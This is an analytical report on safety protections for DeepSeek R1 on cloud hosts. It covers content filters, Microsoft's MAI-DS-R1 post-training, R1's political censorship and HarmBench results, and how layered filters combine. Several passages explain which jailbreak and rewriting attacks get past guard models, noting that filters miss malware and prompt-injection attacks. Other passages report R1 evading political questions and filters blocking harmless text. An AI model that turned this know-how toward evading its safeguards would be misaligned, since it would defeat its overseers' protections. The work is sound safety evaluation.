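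Some of the rules are likely to block harmless text. Because "developer mode" is a forbidden phrase, the guardrail would block a question about how to turn off developer mode on a phone. One of the sample phrases for the jailbreak topic is a request for a story about a character who needs to do something harmful, a description that also fits most crime fiction. When set to high, the content filters block text even if they classify it as harmful with only low confidence.

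These errors add up, since one objection from any rule is enough. If each of k rules wrongly blocks a share f of harmless prompts, and their mistakes are independent, the share of harmless prompts that the guardrail blocks is

1 − (1 − f)^k

Ten rules that each wrongly block 1% of harmless prompts would together block 9.6% of them. Protect AI suggests adjusting the grounding thresholds and making the search patterns more precise. Looser rules may let more attacks through, so a customer needs to measure both wrongly blocked prompts and missed attacks after every change.

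The 85.7% figure does not show whether Amazon's or Microsoft's software protects R1 better. PointGuard ran its own attacks against Azure's standard filter, while Protect AI ran different attacks against a guardrail written for the test. A typical Bedrock customer who switches on a few filters at medium strength would have a weaker guardrail than Protect AI's, and a customer who follows the sample code would have no guardrail.

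### What other hosts provided

DeepSeek itself advises companies that build services on R1 to add a filter. The hosts' own pages show how far each one did this for its customers:

| Host | DeepSeek model | Filter | Published safety review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | R1 | On by default, with an opt-out | Announced a review, without results |
| Amazon Bedrock | R1 | Optional, strongly recommended | None on the model card |
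| Google Cloud | R1-0528 | Optional, recommended | None in the launch post or model documentation |
| Nvidia | R1 | None mentioned on the model card | None on the model card |
| IBM watsonx.ai | Distilled Llama versions | Optional | None in the announcement |
| Together AI | More than 100 models, R1 not named | Optional | None for R1 |

A host may run checks that it does not advertise, so the table shows only what customers could learn from these pages.

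Google began offering R1 as a managed service in July 2025, about four months after Amazon's serverless version. Nardini and Bhagwat (2025) announced it in *Build with more flexibility*, noting that running R1 can take eight advanced Nvidia chips. They mention that R1's servers have no outbound internet access, which protects customers' data, but they do not mention a content filter. Google Cloud's documentation, *DeepSeek models*, recommends connecting R1-0528 to Model Armor, a service that screens prompts and answers, for "production-ready safety", which implies that the model is not ready for production without such an addition.

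Nvidia offered R1 as a trial service for developers. Its model card, *DeepSeek-R1*, warns that the model may produce toxic responses, especially to toxic prompts, and leaves it to developers to check that R1 suits their purpose and to deal with misuse. The sample code prints the reasoning text before the answer. The card also repeats DeepSeek's advice not to use a system prompt, the separate field where developers usually put standing instructions. A developer following that advice would have to put any instructions about what to refuse in the same field as the user's text, where an attacker may find them easier to override.

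Nvidia supplies separate filtering models that developers can run alongside R1. One of them, described in Nvidia's *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3*, sorts unsafe text into 23 categories and supports nine languages. It has about eight billion parameters, so it needs much less compute than V3, the 671-billion-parameter model that reviews answers in DeepSeek's own filter.

IBM hosted two distilled Llama models instead of the full R1. IBM says in *Open source DeepSeek R1 Distilled Models now available on watsonx.ai* that users "can take advantage of" its built-in guardrails, which suggests that users have to opt in. IBM has also offered a beta version of a newer filter, based on its Granite Guardian model, with adjustable sensitivity for users' prompts.

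Together AI, which rents out access to open models, lets developers turn on filtering by adding the name of a safety model to a request. Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta, then screens the response. This takes far less work than building a guardrail on Bedrock, but requests that don't name a safety model are not screened this way. The choice of classifier also depends on what the company hosts, and Together AI's *Llama Guard 4 12B* lists a more recent version of the classifier as unavailable on its serverless service.

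## MAI-DS-R1: what Microsoft changed in the weights

R1 avoids many questions about Chinese politics. In April 2025, Microsoft released MAI-DS-R1, a version it had post-trained to answer political questions and to refuse harmful questions more often. Microsoft had to change the weights to get those political answers because a filter around R1 cannot make the model answer a question it avoids.

In Microsoft's own tests, the share of questions blocked for political reasons that got an answer rose from 30.7% to 99.3%. The share of HarmBench requests that got a harmful answer fell from 44.1% to 20.9%. More than half of that fall came from requests for copyrighted text, and the model improved much less on cybercrime.

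### Political censorship inside the model

DeepSeek's website deletes some political answers, but the R1 model also censors answers when it runs on other computers. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, collected 10,030 English questions that trigger this behaviour. They took topics from an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet and gathered questions from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o. They discarded questions that any of three non-Chinese models flagged as unsafe, and kept those that R1 censored.

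In 97.3% of cases, R1 gave these questions a stock patriotic reply, for instance that Taiwan has belonged to China since ancient times, and in the other 2.7% it declined to answer. Either way, it left its reasoning text empty. It also censored 99.6% of the same questions in Chinese, 81.3% in Korean and 61.2% in Farsi.

These rates are high partly because the researchers had selected questions that R1 censored. But they also wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 topics, and R1 censored every question on 66 of the topics. V3, which shares R1's base model, censored only 13.4% of the original 10,030 questions. Most of R1's censorship therefore probably came from its own later training.

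### Why the two aims conflict

Microsoft wanted the model to answer more questions on some subjects and fewer on others, but post-training on one subject can also change a model's answers on others. In another experiment, Naseh and colleagues trained a small model on 1,000 reasoning examples and mixed in a few censored replies about Taiwan. With ten such replies, the model censored 82% of new questions about Taiwan, and with 30, it censored 95.5%. The censorship also spread to other Chinese political topics.

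The effects of training a model to answer can presumably spread in the same way. After hundreds of thousands of examples of frank answers to delicate questions, a model might become more likely to explain how to make a nerve agent. Training it to refuse such requests could then make it evasive about Tiananmen Square again.

Political requests can also be harmful. Naseh and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83% of an older public set of 1,156 prompts on topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. Many of the prompts asked for something dangerous in a political setting. A model should explain why people protested in Hong Kong but refuse to explain how to make petrol bombs for the next protest. Both requests use the same political words, so the model has to distinguish them by the user's intent.

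Microsoft emphasized the first aim in its publicity. When announcing the model, GitHub mentioned access to previously restricted information and better reliability, but not the refusal of harmful requests.

### R1-1776, a version with only the first aim

Perplexity, an AI search company, had already released R1-1776, a version of R1 that it post-trained only to remove the political censorship. The name refers to the year of the American Declaration of Independence. According to Naseh and colleagues, Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and trained the model on 40,000 prompts in several languages.

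In its Hugging Face announcement of *R1 1776*, Perplexity describes a test with more than 1,000 examples, in which human annotators and AI judges looked for evasive or sanitised replies. The company also reports that the model matched R1 in mathematics and reasoning. The announcement does not include a test of harmful requests.

In an outside test for censorship, Naseh and colleagues sent R1-1776 all 10,030 of their questions and found no censored replies. They had also obtained uncensored answers from the original R1. GPT-4.1 compared the two models' answers and judged the original's more accurate 58% of the time. In one case, according to GPT-4.1, R1-1776 wrongly described the activist Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests.

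In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) found a different problem in a smaller version of R1-1776 with 70 billion parameters. The model discussed political topics freely when its weights were stored at 16 bits each. When the researchers rounded the weights to eight bits, a common way to save memory called quantization, the model again refused ten groups of political topics. Perplexity's own service showed similar censorship, and a Perplexity engineer confirmed that it was running a quantized copy. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

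Post-training often changes weights only slightly, so rounding them to fewer bits can probably erase part of its effect. This could matter for MAI-DS-R1, because Microsoft published both 16-bit and eight-bit copies and does not say which it tested. Microsoft's eight-bit format may behave differently from the one Rager and colleagues used, but anyone relying on the new refusals should still test the copy they plan to run.

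### The training data

Microsoft combined two sets of prompts, according to the model's catalogue entry, *MAI-DS-R1*. The first was 110,000 safety examples from Tulu 3, a public collection of data and methods for post-training language models. Microsoft's staff developed the second, about 350,000 prompts in many languages on topics where people had reported bias in R1.

Microsoft does not list the parts of Tulu 3 that it used. But according to *Tulu 3* (2024), the collection has three sets of safety and "non-compliance" prompts, and their sizes add up to 110,983:

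| Source | Prompts | Content |
|---|---|---|
| CoCoNot (Tulu 3) | 10,983 | Requests that a model should decline or query, including unsafe, incomplete and impossible ones |
| WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix (Tulu 3) | 100,000 | Direct and disguised prompts, some harmful and some harmless |
| Microsoft | About 350,000 | Multilingual prompts on topics with reported bias |

The disguised prompts can help the model to recognise jailbreaks, and the harmless prompts can help it to avoid refusing safe requests. If every training example that mentioned explosives ended in a refusal, the model might refuse to explain how a quarry works. The Tulu developers found that pairing harmful prompts with similar harmless ones helped to prevent this.

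They also measured how the safety data affected other skills. When they trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model without it, the model's average safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while its school mathematics score barely changed, from 76.2 to 76.9. R1 is far larger and reasons at length, but this result gave Microsoft some reason to expect that safety training would not damage R1's reasoning.

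Microsoft's safety examples far outnumbered the 12,000 harmlessness questions in R1's last round of training. Microsoft released MAI-DS-R1 only about a month after the first training run, which its data summary dates to March 2025 (Microsoft, 2025).

### How R1 supplied its own training examples

The answers in Tulu 3 come without the long reasoning text that R1 writes. If Microsoft had trained R1 on them directly, the model might have learned to skip its reasoning. Microsoft instead gave both sets of prompts to R1 and had it write the reasoning and the final answers:

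prompts → R1 writes reasoning and answers → Microsoft trains R1 on them → MAI-DS-R1

Microsoft does not name the training method. The usual one for such data is supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts the weights to make each example reply more likely. For each example, it reduces this quantity:

loss = −Σ log p(next token | prompt and earlier tokens)

The sum runs over all the tokens in the reply. If the reply contains reasoning about a request for a bomb, followed by a refusal, training makes both more likely.

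R1 avoided most of the political questions in Microsoft's test and answered many harmful ones, so training it on its own unedited replies should have reinforced both behaviors. Microsoft must have obtained better replies, but it does not explain how. It could have asked R1 each question several times and kept only the good replies. It could also have given R1 instructions when generating the replies, such as "answer factually" or "decline if this is dangerous", and left those instructions out of the training data. Either method would train the model to do by default what it had previously done only sometimes or when told.

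### Results on blocked topics

For its test of political questions, Microsoft used about 3,300 prompts in 11 languages on topics that R1 tends to block. It counted how many prompts got a real answer and gave each reply a "satisfaction" score from 0 to 4 for how well it addressed the question.

| Measure | R1 | R1-1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 30.7% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| Satisfaction (0–4) | 1.68 | 2.76 | 3.62 |

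Both post-trained models answered almost everything. The difference between them in the first row comes to about seven prompts. (In its summary, Microsoft writes that MAI-DS-R1 "blocked 99.3% of samples", which is plainly a slip for "unblocked".)

The gap in satisfaction is larger, but Microsoft wrote both the test and most of the training data, and it does not say whether the two cover the same topics. If they do, MAI-DS-R1 had an advantage over R1-1776, which Perplexity trained on its own list of topics.

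Satisfaction also measures relevance, not truth, and its scoring can be generous. R1 averaged 1.68, but the questions it answered could have contributed at most 1.23 to that average, even if every answer had earned the full four points. The blocked replies must therefore have averaged at least 0.65, so some stock replies probably earned points.

### Results on harmful requests

Microsoft measured harmful answers with 320 requests from HarmBench. *HarmBench* (2024) divides the benchmark's text requests into three kinds. Standard requests are short and self-contained, copyright requests ask for copyrighted text, and contextual requests supply background for the model to use. One contextual request gives a voter's profile and asks for a personal email persuading her that a party was stuffing ballot boxes.

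Microsoft reports only percentages, but the counts can be recovered. HarmBench reserves some requests for development, and *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) reports that the test portion contains 159 standard ones. That leaves 161 of Microsoft's 320 requests. If 81 of those are contextual and 80 are about copyright, Microsoft's percentages for both kinds match whole numbers of requests, and the totals match too.

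| Kind of request | Requests | R1 | R1-1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 159 | 41 (25.8%) | 46 (28.9%) | 20 (12.6%) |
| Contextual | 81 | 40 (49.4%) | 45 (55.6%) | 26 (32.1%) |
| Copyright | 80 | 60 (75.0%) | 63 (78.7%) | 21 (26.3%) |
| All | 320 | 141 (44.1%) | 154 (48.1%) | 67 (20.9%) |
| All except copyright | 240 | 81 (33.8%) | 91 (37.9%) | 46 (19.2%) |

Microsoft's post-training reduced the number of harmful answers from 141 to 67. More than half of that reduction came from copyright cases, such as reproducing a song, which fell by 65%, from 60 to 21. On the other 240 requests, harmful answers fell by 43%, from 81 to 46, which lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from about 34% to 19%. This is still a substantial improvement, and much too large to be due to chance.

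The improvement was smallest on contextual requests, where about two thirds of the harmful answers remained. These may also be the requests where a model gives a criminal the most help, because the answers are hard to find online. One of HarmBench's makers searched Google for ten minutes on each of 20 contextual requests and found no answers. For a comparable older benchmark, half of the searches succeeded.

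Microsoft's figure of 44.1% for R1 is close to the 42% in DeepSeek's own HarmBench test with the filter off and the reasoning hidden, but the two companies may have used different requests and graders.

R1-1776 gave 13 more harmful answers than R1. With 320 requests, that difference could easily be due to chance, so removing the political censorship did little measurable damage to R1's other refusals. However, eight of the 13 were about misinformation, the subject closest to politics. This is weak evidence that removing censorship also weakens refusals on nearby subjects, which would make it conflict with the aim of preventing harmful answers.

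### Cybercrime and other subjects

Microsoft also sorted the same requests by subject and graded the reasoning text separately from the answers. The table shows the percentage of requests for which the reasoning was harmful and the percentage for which the answer was. The request counts are again calculated from the percentages.

| Subject | Requests | Answer: R1 | Answer: R1-1776 | Answer: MAI-DS-R1 | Reasoning: R1 | Reasoning: R1-1776 | Reasoning: MAI-DS-R1 |
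|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 80 | 75.0% | 78.7% | 26.3% | 46.3% | 47.5% | 6.2% |
| Misinformation | 54 | 50.0% | 64.8% | 31.5% | 51.9% | 50.0% | 25.9% |
| Illegal activities | 53 | 18.9% | 17.0% | 1.9% | 32.1% | 24.5% | 1.9% |
| Cybercrime | 52 | 51.9% | 50.0% | 38.5% | 38.5% | 21.2% | 30.8% |
| Chemical and biological | 42 | 35.7% | 42.9% | 14.3% | 50.0% | 28.6% | 16.7% |
| Harassment | 21 | 0% | 4.8% | 0% | 4.8% | 4.8% | 0% |
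| General harm | 18 | 11.1% | 11.1% | 11.1% | 11.1% | 11.1% | 0% |
| All | 320 | 44.1% | 48.1% | 20.9% | 39.4% | 32.5% | 13.4% |

MAI-DS-R1 gave harmful answers to one of the 53 requests about illegal activities, compared with ten for R1. On chemical and biological weapons and drugs, it gave harmful answers to six of 42 requests, down from 15 for R1. The results are encouraging, but six is still a lot on a subject where one accurate answer could be dangerous.

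MAI-DS-R1 improved much less on cybercrime, where harmful answers fell from 27 to 20 out of 52, a drop that could be due to chance. Those 20 answers make up 43% of all its failures outside copyright. The new weights add the least protection here, and Azure's default filter does little to make up for it because it mostly misses malicious code.

Microsoft does not explain the weak result. DeepSeek trained R1 heavily on programming, so the model may treat such requests as ordinary coding tasks. Ambiguous requests are a less likely explanation, because HarmBench's developers removed or rewrote requests that many people might make for innocent reasons, such as a request to write an encryption function.

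### Safer reasoning text

On the 240 requests that did not involve copyright, R1 wrote harmful reasoning 89 times and harmful answers 81 times. For chemical and biological requests, half of its reasoning was harmful, compared with about a third of its answers. Across all requests, including copyright, the harmful share was lower for reasoning (39.4%) than for answers (44.1%), because R1 often reproduces protected text only in its answer.

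Unlike R1, MAI-DS-R1 wrote harmful reasoning less often than harmful answers (38 times versus 46, excluding copyright). Its training examples included reasoning as well as answers, which probably explains why both improved. An application that displays the reasoning is therefore safer with MAI-DS-R1 than with R1, though cybercrime is again an exception, with harmful reasoning for 16 of 52 requests.

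R1-1776's reasoning also seems safer than R1's, but this may be a measurement error. Microsoft reports 67 "parse errors" for R1-1776's reasoning, 26 for R1's and none for MAI-DS-R1's. It does not define the term, which presumably means that a program could not separate the reasoning from the answer or could not read the grader's verdict. The reported percentages correspond to whole numbers of responses only if the total includes these cases, so Microsoft probably counted them as harmless. Without them, the rate of harmful reasoning would be 41% for R1-1776 and 43% for R1. This problem does not explain MAI-DS-R1's improvement, since that model had no parse errors.

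### Effects on reasoning ability

Microsoft ran the three models on about twenty benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. A selection shows the pattern:

| Benchmark | R1 | R1-1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 86.7% | 86.3% | 87.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 95.3% | 95.4% | 94.9% |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 83.3% | 85.3% | 84.3% |
| MGSM (school mathematics in Chinese) | 88.0% | 79.6% | 90.0% |
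| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 73.3% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 86.6% | 84.1% | 86.0% |
| LiveCodeBench, overall | 53.1% | 48.4% | 63.2% |
| LiveCodeBench, code generation | 70.0% | 67.0% | 69.2% |
| LiveCodeBench, code completion | 26.0% | 20.0% | 54.0% |

MAI-DS-R1 did about as well as R1 on most of these benchmarks. The identical AIME scores are not very precise, because they come from only 60 attempts per model. The competition has 30 problems, Microsoft ran each twice, and every model succeeded in 44 attempts. R1-1776's clearest loss was in Chinese mathematics, where its score dropped by more than eight points. Perplexity had reported no loss of reasoning ability, but its announcement does not name this benchmark.

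Oddly, MAI-DS-R1 scored more than twice as high as R1 on code completion, where a model finishes a partly written program. This accounts for the whole rise in the overall LiveCodeBench score, since the model's score for writing complete programs fell slightly.

Training on safety examples and political questions should not make a model better at programming, and Microsoft does not explain the rise. MAI-DS-R1 may follow the required format better, for example by continuing the program it receives instead of starting again. Its lack of parse errors fits that explanation. Shorter reasoning could also explain the rise, because Microsoft cut off replies at about 8,000 tokens and a model that reasoned more briefly would finish more often. But shorter reasoning should also have helped with complete programs, where there was no gain.

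Microsoft roughly halved R1's rate of harmful answers without a general loss of reasoning ability. The model can therefore reason at length and still refuse many more harmful requests, and too little safety training remains the simpler explanation for R1's behaviour than the reasoning itself. These results only partly answer whether reasoning makes R1 less safe, because Microsoft's test does not seem to have included jailbreaks.

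### Jailbreaks and unnecessary refusals

Microsoft calls its measure the attack success rate but does not name a method of attack. HarmBench can test a model with automated attacks, human-written jailbreaks or the plain requests. Microsoft probably used the plain requests, as it does for its safety leaderboard. R1's 44.1% is consistent with this, since Cisco's search for jailbreaks succeeded every time.

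MAI-DS-R1's 20.9% therefore probably applies only to undisguised requests, and its rate under jailbreaks could be much higher. The disguised prompts from Tulu 3 should help somewhat, but they are a fixed set, and attackers can invent new disguises.

*HarmBench* tested 33 models with 18 methods of attack and found that every model did badly against at least one. The paper warns that training against a limited set of attacks may not protect a model from others. In one of its experiments, a program kept rewriting the attacks while a model learned to refuse them. That model then resisted the same type of attack much better than other models did. Microsoft does not describe any training of this kind.

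Microsoft also reports no test of unnecessary refusals, such as refusing a nurse's question about a fatal dose. MAI-DS-R1 answered 99.3% of the blocked political questions, but Microsoft trained it to answer questions of that kind, so the result doesn't show how it treats harmless questions about medicines or computer security.

Microsoft later built this trade-off into the training of a reasoning model of its own. According to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1*, the company treated harmful answers and unnecessary refusals as defects in the same reward, weighted by the severity of the possible harm. It trained safety together with the model's other abilities, whereas it had added safety to R1 after that model was finished.

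On Hugging Face, Microsoft warns that MAI-DS-R1 may still be vulnerable to adversarial prompts and may produce harmful content, and advises developers to add content filtering and monitoring. Azure's default filter covered the hosted version, as it did R1.

### Outside tests and availability

All the published measurements of MAI-DS-R1's safety seem to come from Microsoft. Outside researchers have tested R1-1776 for political censorship, but they don't appear to have tested MAI-DS-R1 for either censorship or jailbreaks. One reason may be that few people used the downloadable version. Hugging Face counted 284 downloads of MAI-DS-R1 in one month and 57,030 of R1-1776 in what may have been a different month.

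An outside test of MAI-DS-R1 would now take more effort. Microsoft has retired the model from Azure, and no provider has offered it since 12 December 2025 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts, according to OpenRouter's *MAI DS R1* (2025). A tester would have to download the weights and run them on the same expensive hardware that R1 needs. The most useful test would send the same jailbreaks to R1 and MAI-DS-R1 with no filter around either model.

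## How much of the safety each layer supplies

Nobody seems to have published a test of MAI-DS-R1 behind Azure's filter, so the combined effect of the filter and the post-training can only be estimated from tests of each one alone. In those tests, each removed most harmful answers on some subjects and very few on others. Both do badly on malicious code, so an estimate that assumes they fail independently would be too optimistic.

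### A model with two numbers

Suppose that the weights produce an unsafe answer to a share u of harmful requests, and that the wrapper lets a fraction m of those answers through. Then

share of requests with an unsafe answer that reaches the user = u × m

The remaining fraction, m, is the unsafe rate with the protection divided by the unsafe rate without it. If the model gives unsafe answers to 40 of 100 requests and the filter lets a tenth of those answers through, users get four unsafe answers and m is 0.1. A filter that removes every unsafe answer has an m of 0, and one that removes none has an m of 1. Blocking a prompt before the model runs counts as removing the answer the model would have given.

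For post-training, the same ratio is the new model's unsafe rate divided by the old model's. The table gives the ratios for the results in *DeepSeek-R1*, PointGuard AI's test of Azure, and Microsoft's catalogue entry for MAI-DS-R1.

| Protection | Requests | Unsafe rate, without → with | Remaining fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's filter | Jailbreaks | 85.9% → 4.3% | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek's filter | Plain questions | 25.2% → 8.5% | 0.34 |
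| Azure's filter | Jailbreaks | 37.6% → 5.0% | 0.13 |
| Azure's filter | Prompt injection | 57.1% → 40% | 0.70 |
| Azure's filter | Malware | 96.7% → 93.8% | 0.97 |
| Post-training (MAI-DS-R1) | All 320 HarmBench requests | 44.1% → 20.9% | 0.47 |
| Post-training (MAI-DS-R1) | Illegal activities | 18.9% → 1.9% | 0.10 |
| Post-training (MAI-DS-R1) | Cybercrime | 51.9% → 38.5% | 0.74 |

The safety each protection supplies varies widely with the kind of request. Azure's filter ranges from 0.13 to 0.97 and the post-training from 0.10 to 0.74, so a single figure for either would mostly reflect the tester's choice of requests.

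### Why the fractions cannot be ranked

The results for DeepSeek's filter (0.05), Azure's filter (0.13) and Microsoft's post-training (0.47), where lower is better, don't show which works best, because the three tests used different requests, attacks and judges. The 0.47 probably comes from undisguised requests. A quarter of those requests were about copyright, and without them the figure rises to 0.57. The two lower figures come from different sets of jailbreaks.

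Some of the fractions also rest on very few cases. MAI-DS-R1's 0.10 for illegal activities compares one harmful answer with ten, and a second harmful answer would have doubled it. PointGuard's 5.0% could be a single success in 20 tests, which has a 95% interval of 0.1% to 25%. In that case, Azure's 0.13 for jailbreaks could be between almost zero and about two thirds.

The fraction also depends on the attacker, so a larger sample would not solve the problem. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) put the same guard model, an eight-billion-parameter classifier, around the small chat model Vicuna-7B and attacked it in two ways. They used 100 harmful requests and ran each attack three times.

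One attack, a genetic search, combined ready-made framing sentences and kept the combinations that worked best. It succeeded 74% of the time without the guard and 3% with it, a remaining fraction of 0.04. In the other attack, a language model read the target's replies and rewrote the request itself. It succeeded 22% of the time without the guard and 19% with it, a remaining fraction of 0.87.

The second attack got past the guard more often, although it used only about 24 prompts per request, compared with 720 for the genetic search. According to Alotaibi and Ahmed, the guard flagged the framing sentences as a jailbreak but classified many of the rewritten requests as harmless. DeepSeek's 0.05 was measured with ready-made jailbreak templates, so it may be as specific to its attack as the guard's 0.04 was.

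When the attacks and the judge are the same, comparing a filter with safety training is fair, but the winner can still change from one attack to the next. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) reports how often several defences stopped jailbreaks based on HarmBench. For one model, the average was 25% with no added defence, 75% with Llama Guard as a filter and 85% with the paper's own safety training. The remaining fractions are therefore 0.33 for the filter and 0.20 for the training. Against one attack the filter stopped only 40% and the training 88%, while against another the filter did better, with 87% against 71%. (The judge for these figures was also Llama Guard, which may have favoured the filter.)

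### When both layers miss the same requests

If Microsoft's two protections multiplied, the estimate for MAI-DS-R1 behind Azure's filter would be

44.1% × 0.47 × 0.13 ≈ 2.8%

This figure would be unreliable even without the mismatch between plain requests and jailbreaks, because it is accurate only if the filter misses the same fraction of MAI-DS-R1's unsafe answers as of R1's. Post-training removes some kinds of unsafe answer more than others, and those that remain may be the kinds the filter is also more likely to miss.

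Alotaibi and Ahmed give the exact formula for two layers that both judge the same request. If one fails on a share p₁ of requests and the other on a share p₂, the share on which both fail is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two layers' failures. Multiplying their failure rates is correct only if ρ is zero, meaning that a failure by one layer does not change the chance of a failure by the other. Suppose the weights fail on 20% of requests and the filter on 10%. Multiplication predicts that both fail on 2% of requests. With a modest correlation of 0.3, both fail on 5.6%, nearly three times as many.

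Layers that work in similar ways are more likely to fail together. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested pairs of layers that check the actions of AI agents. When a list of text-matching rules was paired with a language model, 1.3% of dangerous actions got past both, close to the 1.4% predicted by multiplying their separate miss rates. When two language models were paired, 5.2% got past both, compared with a predicted 1.1%.

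In R1's case, malicious code is the clearest weakness shared by Azure's filter and Microsoft's post-training. The filter let through 97% of PointGuard's malware requests. If it let through the same share of MAI-DS-R1's 20 harmful answers on cybercrime, about 19 would still reach the user. On violence, either layer alone might stop most requests.

A shared weakness of this kind spoils the estimate for the whole test even if the layers multiply perfectly within each subject. The following numbers are invented. The original model gives 100 unsafe answers about violence and 100 about malware:

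| System (invented numbers) | Violence | Malware | Total | Remaining fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no filter | 100 | 100 | 200 | – |
| Post-trained model, no filter | 10 | 80 | 90 | 0.45 |
| Original model, filter | 10 | 100 | 110 | 0.55 |
| Post-trained model, filter | 1 | 80 | 81 | 0.41 |

The fully protected system gave 81 unsafe answers, 80 of them malware. That is more than the roughly 50 expected from multiplying the overall rates, 0.45 and 0.55. The filter let through 55% of the original model's unsafe answers but 90% of the post-trained model's, because post-training had already removed most of the ones the filter could catch.

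Layers can also stop the same requests, which makes a filter's own statistics misleading. *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes tests of the filters on three unnamed cloud platforms in early 2025. Unit 42 sent 123 jailbreak prompts to the same model on each platform. When only the output filters were on, they blocked two answers on one platform, one on another and none on the third. The model had already refused many of the prompts, so there was nothing to block. Unit 42 does not count those refusals, so its figures do not show how many harmful answers the output filters missed.

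A filter can also block many prompts without adding much safety. On Llama-2, which refuses much more readily than Vicuna, one of Alotaibi and Ahmed's filters blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts but hardly changed the number of successful attacks, because nearly all of the blocked prompts would have failed anyway.

### Which layer gets the credit

Overlap also makes it impossible to state one correct share of the credit for each layer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model without protection gives 100 unsafe answers. Post-training alone would leave 40 of them, a filter alone would leave 30, and both together leave 20. Together they prevent 80, but the split depends on the order in which the layers go in:

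| Order (invented numbers) | Credit to post-training | Credit to the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training first | 60 | 20 |
| Filter first | 10 | 70 |

Post-training accounts for three quarters of the prevented unsafe answers if it is counted first and an eighth if it is counted second, though the system is the same. The difference comes from 50 answers that either layer would have prevented alone, which are credited to whichever layer is counted first. Averaging the two orders, a method from game theory called the Shapley value, gives 35 prevented answers to post-training and 45 to the filter. This is a reasonable convention, but it does not show the effect of removing a layer. Unsafe answers would rise from 20 to 40 without the filter and from 20 to 30 without the post-training.

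The number of unsafe answers each layer prevents depends on the order in which the layers are counted, even when their effects multiply. If post-training halves 100 unsafe answers and a filter then removes nine tenths of the rest, post-training prevents 50 and the filter 45. In the other order, the filter prevents 90 and post-training only 5. In either order, post-training leaves 0.5 of the unsafe answers present before it is applied and the filter leaves 0.1, which is a good reason to report these fractions instead of shares of the credit.

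Published tests often add layers in only one order. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a small model for security work that passed 54.25% of HarmBench tests without protection. It passed 93% with a system prompt containing standing instructions, and 98.25% with both the system prompt and Llama Guard. On 400 requests, those rates mean 183, 28 and 7 failures. The system prompt appears to have prevented 155 failures and Llama Guard only 21, but the developers did not test Llama Guard by itself, and it might have caught most of the 155.

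### Published tests that come close

A crossed test avoids these problems by measuring all four combinations of two models and a filter that is on or off. If the two protections multiply, the unsafe rate with both should be

unsafe rate with both = (rate with better weights only × rate with filter only) ÷ rate with neither

Two published sets of results allow this check, though neither includes MAI-DS-R1. One is DeepSeek's test of its filter on R1 and V3. In the other, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran Vicuna and Llama-2 with and without the same guard model. The model with the higher unsafe rate takes the place of the unprotected weights here:

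| Test | Neither | Better weights only | Filter only | Both, predicted | Both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 and V3, plain questions | 25.2% | 17.6% | 8.5% | 5.9% | 5.3% |
| R1 and V3, jailbreaks | 85.9% | 36.4% | 4.3% | 1.8% | 2.3% |
| Vicuna and Llama-2, genetic search | 74% | 14.7% | 3.0% | 0.6% | 1.3% |

Multiplication predicts the results fairly well in all three rows. The largest relative gap is in the last row, where four of 300 attacks succeeded and the formula predicts about two, but that difference could easily be chance. DeepSeek's filter was about equally effective for R1 and V3, even though V3 was also the reviewer and one might expect it to miss its own mistakes.

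These results are mildly encouraging for combining two layers, but they do not settle the question for MAI-DS-R1, because V3 and R1 differ in much more than safety training, and Vicuna and Llama-2 are separate models. In DeepSeek's results, both layers were also weak on questions about discrimination, which is not visible in the overall rates. V3 was no safer than R1 on these questions (20.3% unsafe against 19.7%), and the filter let through 40% of V3's unsafe answers and 46% of R1's. On illegal behaviour, V3 was much safer than R1, and the filter let through only about a fifth of each model's unsafe answers.

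Two protections can also work better together than multiplying their separate effects would predict. DeepSeek's HarmBench test tried the filter and hiding R1's reasoning text, separately and together. Of 400 requests, R1 failed on about 260 with neither protection, 168 with the reasoning hidden, 43 with the filter on, and about 15 with both. Multiplying the separate effects would give 28 failures with both. The combination probably did better because the filter was worse at catching harmful reasoning than harmful answers, so hiding the reasoning removed what the filter tended to miss.

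The broadest comparison of models and filters does not provide the number needed for this check. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, attacked seven models and ran the prompts and answers through several filters. For each combination they report how often the attack worked on the model and how often the exchange passed the filter, but not how often both happened. The results for one attack, AutoDAN, with Llama Guard as the filter show why this matters:

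| Model | Attack works on the model | Exchange passes the filter | Possible remaining fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 98% | 13% | 0.11 to 0.13 |
| Llama-2-7B | 17% | 35% | 0 to 1 |

Nearly every attack worked on Mistral, so nearly every exchange that passed the filter must have contained a harmful answer. Llama-2 usually refused, so the 35% that passed could all be refusals, making the combination of model and filter perfectly safe, or could include every successful attack, meaning the filter stopped none of them. Llama Guard flagged 81% of Mistral's answers but only 28% of Llama-2's, a difference that reflects the models more than the filter.

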